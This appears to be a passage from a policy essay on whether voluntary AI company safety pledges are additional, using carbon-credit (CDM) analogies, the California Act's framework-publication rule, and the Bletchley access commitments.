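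Real pledges may not have this effect. Anthropic's promise to pause was public, prominent and its own, but the company still withdrew it. This shows that a company can abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, though a promise of outside testing costs far less to keep than a promise to pause. The effect also depends on what "existing practices and arrangements" means in the Paris text. If it means those of November 2026, the clause could set a minimum. If it means whatever the company is doing at the time, a company could stop using evaluators without breaking the pledge.

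A law can make companies less likely to drop precautions without requiring any particular one. Under the California Act, a large developer must follow the framework it has published. It can still weaken its promises, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In terms of the earlier model, the Act raises P for any measure that a company writes into its framework. One could test this by recording what frameworks contained when the Act took effect, then comparing how often covered and uncovered companies dropped measures afterwards. With so few companies, the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

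### Whether the counterfactual can be known

Another objection is that the whole exercise is misguided because nobody can establish what a company would have done without its pledge. The Executive Board could not find out why China's planning agency had set a price for wind power, even with tariff records to examine. An analyst of AI pledges would have to reconstruct the motives of a few executives under heavy competitive pressure, without seeing their companies' accounts. Cotra makes a related objection to the current interest in auditing AI companies, arguing that talk of verification is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. A test of additionality needs such claims even more than an audit does, because it compares them with a hypothetical world without the pledge.

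The objection is strong for measures like the four-week test, where a few million either way could change the answer and only the company has the figures. It is weaker at the extremes. A promise to keep a finished model off the market would be the closest equivalent to burning HFC-23, since the company gives up most of the model's income and gets little in return. If the company keeps such a promise, the reason is probably the promise or the danger behind it, though a company might also hold back a model that is too expensive to run. At the other extreme, a promise to keep doing what most leading developers did the year before adds nothing at the time of signing, and a dated count of the developers already doing it is enough to show this.

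Without estimating what companies would have done otherwise, outsiders can also check whether they kept their promises. The CDM issued credits only after an auditor had measured a project's emission cuts, but nobody had to certify the Bletchley promises before the developers took credit for them. About six months after the summit, three of the four developers had reportedly yet to provide access.
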